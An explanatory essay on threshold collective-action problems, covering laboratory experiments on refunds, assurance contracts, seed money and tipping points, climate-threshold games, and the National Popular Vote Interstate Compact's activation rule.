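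Pirate Wires describes one vote with a real penalty. Aella, a writer and online personality who runs a small social media site called Glosso, had a random tenth of its users choose red or blue. Those who chose blue would permanently lose their accounts if fewer than half chose blue. The result matched the other polls, though Pirate Wires gives no numbers. The penalty was still mild, and people who would risk an account for strangers might not risk their lives.

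Language models are a poor substitute for people in studying this question. Agarwal found that the models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, but small changes in wording altered their answers. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 percent.

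Some people's reasons sound like reasoning about a threshold, even if nobody mentions a pivot probability. In the forum discussion, a supporter of blue says that before seeing any polls he would have stayed with blue if it needed 60 percent and switched to red if it needed 70. Someone who counts every life equally and expects a blue share of about 58 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, should do the same. At a threshold of 60 percent, pressing blue saves 4.4 other lives on average but carries a 66 percent chance of dying. At 70 percent, it saves 0.3 and the presser almost certainly dies.

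## What gets a group past its threshold?

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson gave three reasons why large groups tend to fail at things all their members want. Each member gets only a small fraction of what the group gains, no small subset gains enough to pay for everything itself, and organising many people is expensive. Olson concluded that a large group will act only if somebody compels its members to contribute or gives contributors something others can't have. Trade unions have done both, by making membership a condition of employment and offering members insurance.

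A group's size alone does not seem to stop people from contributing. In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams report that groups of 40 and 100 gave at least as large a share of their money as groups of 4 and 10. But every contribution in those experiments bought a little more of the shared good. When the good has a threshold, a contribution may buy nothing, which gives people another reason to hold back.

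### Fear of waste and free-riding

Suppose again that the footbridge needs three of the five neighbours to pay 6 each and is worth 30 to each neighbour. A neighbour may hold back because they expect too few others to pay and their 6 to be wasted, or because they expect three others to pay and the bridge to be built anyway. Experimenters often call these motives fear and greed, though a person can want to avoid a needless payment without being greedy.

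Some threshold decisions involve only one of the two motives. The driver at the broken traffic signal has only the motive to free-ride, because a single call is enough. The households in the village solar scheme have only the fear of waste, because those who stay out get no benefit. In the button vote, too, the reason to press red is the danger that blue will fail.

Different rules for the footbridge remove different motives. The table shows what a neighbour gains by paying, compared with not paying.

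| Rule | Others fall two or more short | Others fall one short | Others reach the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | −6 | 24 | −6 |
| Refund if the bridge fails | 0 | 24 | −6 |
| Everyone must pay 6 if three volunteer | −6 | 24 | 0 |
| Refund, and everyone must pay if three volunteer | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Refund plus a bonus of 1 if the bridge fails | 1 | 24 | −6 |

### Naming exactly enough people

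The simplest way to get a group past its threshold is to change what members expect of each other without changing the payoffs. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, let members of small groups choose whether to contribute a fixed sum, and a group got its reward only if enough members contributed. Groups that could talk beforehand worked out how many contributors they needed and chose who they would be. All of these groups succeeded, at close to the lowest possible cost. Among groups that could not talk, 35 percent fell short, and slightly more than half of the successful ones paid more than they needed to.

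Naming a trio settles which of the ten possible trios will pay for the bridge. It also makes each of the three pivotal, as long as the other two pay. A named neighbour should pay if there is more than a 20 percent chance that both of the others will, so a 45 percent chance of each paying is enough. Paying is still not a dominant choice, because the money is wasted if one of the others backs out. Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that people contribute because they can expect reasonable behaviour from others in the same position.

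The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of naming contributors from the effect of talking, since every group that could talk also named its contributors. People who make promises face to face may keep them even when they are not pivotal.

Unreasonable people are a bigger problem in larger groups, as van de Kragt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a project needs 51 contributors, each paying a fifth of what success is worth to them, and each person named has a 1 percent chance of forgetting or refusing. Naming exactly 51 people works only 60 percent of the time. Naming 52 raises the chance of success to 90 percent, and each of them has a 31 percent chance of being pivotal, which is above the 20 percent needed to justify paying. Naming 53 would raise the chance of success to 98 percent if they all kept to the plan, but each would have only an 8 percent chance of being pivotal, so a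 self-interested person would do better to drop out.

Contact short of a conversation can help people avoid doing more than the threshold requires. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, half of the 94 pairs briefly sorted rubbish together as avatars in a virtual Italian town before the main recycling task, while the other half did the same exercise alone. The pairs who had met recycled no more than the others, but earned more in total because they did less work beyond the threshold.

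In a group of thousands, an organiser has to name the people who should act. Battaglini and Palfrey studied organisers who privately ask members how burdensome taking part would be, then recommend who should do so. Members must find it worthwhile both to answer honestly and to follow the recommendation. In large groups, a simple arrangement based on volunteers comes close to the best possible result. Among groups of the same size, organisation helps most where an unorganised group would almost certainly fail.

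### Refunds and compulsory shares

A refund removes the fear of wasting a contribution, because neighbours get their 6 back if fewer than three people pay. Without a refund, the contribution rate falls to zero if it starts below 24 percent. With one, paying is worthwhile whenever the others each pay with any probability below about 77 percent, so even a group that starts out pessimistic will climb to that rate. For a group that starts above 24 percent, the refund only raises the final rate from 76 to 77 percent, and the neighbours build the bridge 91 percent of the time either way.

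A refund makes more difference when the bridge is expensive. At a price of 12 without a refund, paying is not worthwhile at any probability the neighbours might share. With a refund, they can each pay with probability 62 percent, and they build the bridge 71 percent of the time.

With a refund, everyone refusing is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, since a neighbour who pays alone loses nothing. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) that under a refund rule, every equilibrium that passes certain tests for sensible play and robustness to small mistakes provides the good efficiently. Their proof assumes that people know what the good is worth to one another, which the residents deciding on the sea wall do not.

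Refunds have a mixed record in the laboratory. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) compared two rules in three replications of an experiment. Under the "money-back guarantee", contributors got their money back if the group failed. Under the "fair share" rule, non-contributors also had to pay if the group succeeded. Compared with a game with neither rule, the refund made no difference, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly.

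Dawes and colleagues had predicted this because a neighbour who thinks the refund will persuade the others to pay can decide not to pay. The footbridge shows how strong this effect can be.

| Chance that each of the others volunteers | Gain from volunteering with a refund | Gain from volunteering under the fair-share rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | −4.5 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 90% | −4.5 | 1.1 |

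Refunds work best on people who expect the group to fail, while the fair-share rule works best on people who expect it to succeed. Participants' expectations of each other in the experiment partly supported this explanation, but Dawes and colleagues found that it could not account for everything and that motives must matter too.

Isaac, David Schmidtz and Walker, however, found in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989) that a promised refund raised contributions. Charles Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999) found the same, especially when the threshold was high, in games where people could give any amount. This freedom may help explain the disagreement, because a refund can lead people to give a little more, whereas in an all-or-nothing choice it has to persuade them to give the full amount.

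Refunds also helped when the money was going to a real cause. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* reports an experiment in which a university asked 3,000 households to help it reach a fundraising target. A promise to return the money if the campaign fell short increased contributions by about 20 percent, mostly because people gave larger amounts.

The value of the good may matter as much as the rules. Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, pooled earlier experiments and ran new ones, and found that people contributed more when the *step return* was higher. The step return is the good's total value to the group divided by the total cost of reaching the threshold. For the footbridge, it is about 8 (150 divided by 18) at a price of 6 and about 4 at a price of 12.

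Refunds that depend on what other people do are common outside the laboratory. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) gives the examples of Groupon, a website whose discounts took effect only if enough customers bought them, and federal deposit insurance. A depositor who fears that others will empty the bank has a reason to withdraw first. A government guarantee removes that reason, and the government seldom has to pay because the guarantee prevents the panic.

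Combining a refund with the fair-share rule removes both motives. Volunteering is then a weakly dominant choice for every neighbour who values the bridge at more than 6. This is in effect a referendum on a tax, in which three yes votes out of five oblige everyone to pay. The drawback is that a neighbour who values the bridge at only 2 can be forced to pay 6 for it. The fair-share rule also needs somebody with the power to collect the money, which a crowdfunding website does not have.

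### Paying people if the project fails

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), Alexander Tabarrok proposed offering more than a refund. An organiser offers everyone a contract. If enough people sign, each signer pays an agreed price and the organiser provides the good. If too few sign, nobody pays, and the organiser gives each signer a bonus.

For example, ten households would each gain 100 from lights on their lane, which cost 300. The organiser offers a bonus of 5 and can require either all ten households to sign at 35 each or only six at 55 each. The organiser keeps whatever is left over from the payments as profit.

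| Contract | Too few sign, even with this household | This household completes the number | Enough sign without this household |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must sign, at 35 each | Gains 5 | Gains 65 | Cannot happen |
| Six must sign, at 55 each | Gains 5 | Gains 45 | Loses 55 |

If all ten households must sign, each does better by signing, whatever the others do. It signs for the bonus of 5 if it expects the others to refuse, and for the lights if it expects them to sign. All ten therefore sign, and the organiser pays no bonuses.

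However, one refusal stops the project. If each household independently has a 95 percent chance of valuing the lights at more than 35, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent. A household that doesn't want the lights may also sign, hoping to collect the bonus. If the lights are worth 20 to it, it loses 15 if everyone else signs and gains 5 otherwise, so it gains on average by signing if the chance that all the others sign is below 25 percent.

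Requiring only six signatures protects the project from a few refusals but brings back free-riding. An outcome with fewer than six signatures is not an equilibrium, because any household that had not signed would gain by signing. But if the households have no way to decide which six should sign, and all reason alike, each signs with a probability of about 50 percent. At least six then sign only 37 percent of the time, and the organiser pays bonuses the other 63 percent. The bonus works better if the households also agree on who will sign.

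Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested a related scheme in *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses* (2017). People chose how much to give, and if the group fell short of its target, they got their money back with a bonus in proportion to their contribution. Groups reached the target more often with the bonuses than without. Later experiments found that offering bonuses only to early contributors worked about as well and cost less. In all these tests, participants knew the experimenter would pay. A real organiser has to persuade people that the bonus money exists, and has to pay it out if the project fails.

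### Letting people see who has already joined

Most of these remedies keep people's choices separate. Organisers can also let people act in turn and see what others have done, but then their choices are no longer causally independent, as they would be in a secret ballot.

Fundraisers often start by announcing a large gift they have already secured, known as seed money. If a donor has covered two of the three payments for the footbridge, one more payment completes it, and the neighbours face the same volunteer's dilemma as the five drivers at the broken traffic signal. It is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to pay, and in the equilibrium where all five neighbours pay with the same probability, they build the bridge 87 percent of the time.

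In the university's campaign, raising the seed money from 10 to 67 percent of the target increased contributions nearly sixfold. The footbridge model cannot fully explain this, because it predicts that the neighbours will give less in total when there is less left to pay for. Donors may also have taken a large early gift as evidence that somebody had examined the project and thought it worthwhile. The neighbours do not need such evidence because they already know what the bridge is worth.

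Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes how far one visible act can spread. Each person in a crowd of 100 has a personal threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. (This is different from the group's threshold for success.) The personal thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 riot.

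If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot stops at one rioter. An observer might conclude that one crowd was violent and the other peaceful, although they differ only by one point in one person's threshold. If the person with a threshold of *m* goes home and nobody replaces them, exactly *m* people riot. How much one person matters in this crowd therefore depends on their place in the chain, unlike in a secret ballot, where either all the contributors are pivotal or none are.

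The crowd of 100 is fragile, but sharp changes also occur in more ordinary crowds. Suppose the personal thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people end up taking part. If it is 13, almost everyone does, because a few more people are willing to start, and their example brings in others. The number of people willing to act early matters most at the outset, so persuading a few people who are almost ready may achieve much more than persuading the average person.

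Visible choices can also stop a group from cooperating. When participants chose in turn between taking €10 for themselves and protecting a charity donation, nearly everyone who saw that the donation was already lost took the money. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested groups of ten copies of a language model. When the copies could see more of each other's past choices, groups tended to do better in games where everyone gained by acting alike. They did worse in games that rewarded free-riding, including one with a contribution threshold. Their experiments used one small model, so other models and people may respond differently.

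In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) report one of the largest cooperation experiments run in people's own communities. They recruited 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages and put them into anonymous groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, players received 12 lempiras and secretly chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.40 of each lempira they contributed. Players saw the group's result after each round. A session paid about two to six days' income.

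Contributions soon divided into a high path and a low path. Few players switched paths, and moves down were more common than moves up. Groups were very likely to finish on the high path if about 60 percent of their members gave more than average in the first few rounds. Across all the groups, giving fell from just over 7 lempiras a round to about 6, and the number of players giving nothing rose from 165 to 224.

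This game's payoffs had no threshold, so the tipping point must come from how people responded to each other, as in Granovetter's crowd. Papamichalis and colleagues used the random assignment of players to groups, along with earlier rounds of play, to separate groupmates' influence from any tendency of generous groups to stay generous. When a player's groupmates gave 1 lempira more on average in one round, that player gave about 1 lempira more in the next. Groupmates' giving in the same round, which players could not yet see, had almost no effect.

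Players with more friends in the village gave more, and Papamichalis and colleagues suggest starting collective projects with well-connected people. The experiment did not test that advice. Groupmates were anonymous, so the link may only mean that generous people have more friends.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The groups discussed so far knew how many contributions they needed. Countries trying to prevent dangerous climate change do not know how much warming would set off a catastrophe, and several experiments have reproduced features of their problem.

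Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what was left of their money. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the group. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one of ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

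Groups had good reason not to reach the threshold when the risk of loss was 10 percent. If everyone paid an equal share of €20, each member would keep €20, whereas members of a group that paid nothing would keep €36 on average. At 50 percent, both choices left members with the same amount on average. Paying clearly benefited the group only at 90 percent, where paying nothing left each member with €4 on average, yet half of the groups still failed.

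Those groups knew the threshold exactly and were unsure only about what would happen if they missed it. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied uncertainty about both the threshold and the size of the loss. Uncertainty about the loss made little difference, but when groups didn't know where the threshold lay, disaster was almost certain.

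People have less reason to contribute when the threshold is uncertain, because each contribution is less likely to be pivotal. Suppose ten villages can hold back a river with truckloads of sand, which cost 1 each. If they bring too few, the flood costs every village 30. If everyone knows that they need 150 truckloads and each village plans to bring 15, a village that brings one fewer saves 1 but loses 30, so none cuts back. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, bringing one fewer raises the chance of a flood by only 1 percentage point. That costs the village 0.30 on average, less than the 1 it saves. Every village therefore cuts back, although all ten would be better off if each brought 20 truckloads and they were certain to prevent the flood.

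In this example, a village gains by cutting back if the range of uncertainty is wider than 30 truckloads. If the range is 145 to 155, a village that cuts back by one truckload loses 3 on average, so the plan holds again. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths to look for such a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

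Uncertainty has one advantage. If the villages know they need 150 truckloads and have only 120, a village with one more to give has no reason to bring it, but if the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, that truckload might be enough. The experiments suggest that this advantage is small compared with the harm. They also imply that better forecasts may do little to help a group until the range is narrow enough, and then a slight further improvement could make cooperation worthwhile.

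### Agreements that bind only once enough have joined

People can also sign an agreement in advance that takes effect only once enough others sign it. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. With the sentences the prisoner and her clone faced, confessing saves a prisoner 1 year if the other stays silent and 5 years if the other confesses. Before the interrogation, the two prisoners can sign a contract that adds 6 years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Once it is in force, silence is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both stay silent and neither serves the extra years.

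A prisoner who alone was bound by the contract would be badly exposed. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing carries no such risk. Fligler proves that signing is then a dominant choice for any number of players. (By the definition used for the button vote it is weakly dominant, since signing changes nothing if somebody else refuses.)

The same idea would work for the button vote if people could sign an enforceable pledge to press blue that took effect only once more than half of humanity had signed. Signing would carry no risk. But a secret ballot makes the pledge unenforceable, because nobody could check which button a signer had pressed.

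States have written such a condition into law. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among US states to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, instead of the candidate who wins the state. Under the version Vermont enacted, *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (Vermont General Assembly, 2011), the compact takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes (270 of 538) have adopted it.

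This condition protects the states that join early. In 2024, Kamala Harris won California, but Donald Trump won the national popular vote. If California had adopted the rule alone and unconditionally, its 54 electoral votes would have gone to the candidate most of its voters opposed, while states that favoured Trump gave up nothing. Because the Compact was not in force, California's votes went to Harris.

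The condition also removes the incentive to free-ride. Once members hold 270 votes, the national winner becomes president whatever the other states do, so a state gains nothing by staying out. A legislature that wants a national popular vote has the same incentives as the neighbours with both a refund and a compulsory share. Joining achieves the legislature's whole aim if the state is pivotal, and makes no difference if the others fall well short or succeed without it. This may be why states have kept joining for almost two decades, even though the compact has not yet affected an election.

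As of November 2026, 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Compact (Greene, 2026, *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here’s How*). Together they have 222 electoral votes and need 48 more. All 18 states were Democratic-led when they joined. *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028* (Pantazi, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats full control of five more state governments: Pennsylvania (19 electoral votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If all five joined, the total would be 283.

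If no states besides these five join, the Compact needs Pennsylvania, Michigan and any two of Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada. Pennsylvania and Michigan are therefore each pivotal whenever the Compact reaches its threshold. If all five adopt it, any one of the other three could have stayed out without changing the result.

The main remaining obstacle is that some states may not want the Compact to succeed. Voters in swing states are far more likely than others to decide the presidency, and they would lose that advantage under a national popular vote, which would give every voter about the same chance. Nevada's governor vetoed the Compact in 2019 for this reason, although he was a Democrat. For a state with this concern, being pivotal is a reason to refuse, because it loses its special influence only if the Compact reaches 270 electoral votes. All five states that could complete the Compact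 are usually closely contested.

Two deadlines stop members from changing their minds once they can guess who will win. According to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, published by National Popular Vote, which campaigns for the Compact, the Compact governs an election only if it is in effect in states with at least 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term, which also begin on 20 July, remains bound until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Without the withdrawal rule, a state whose preferred candidate was behind in the national polls could leave in October, and the other members could no longer rely on the agreement.

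A court might still refuse to enforce the Compact. The law professor Derek Muller argues that the Constitution requires Congress to approve it, as Pantazi notes. Legislatures also have other priorities, and Michigan did not adopt the Compact when Democrats last controlled its government, in 2023 and 2024. On 2 December, *Dems in Pa. and Other States Are Open to Neutering the Electoral* (Rakich, 2026) described a realistic path for the Compact to take effect, with political and legal hurdles remaining.
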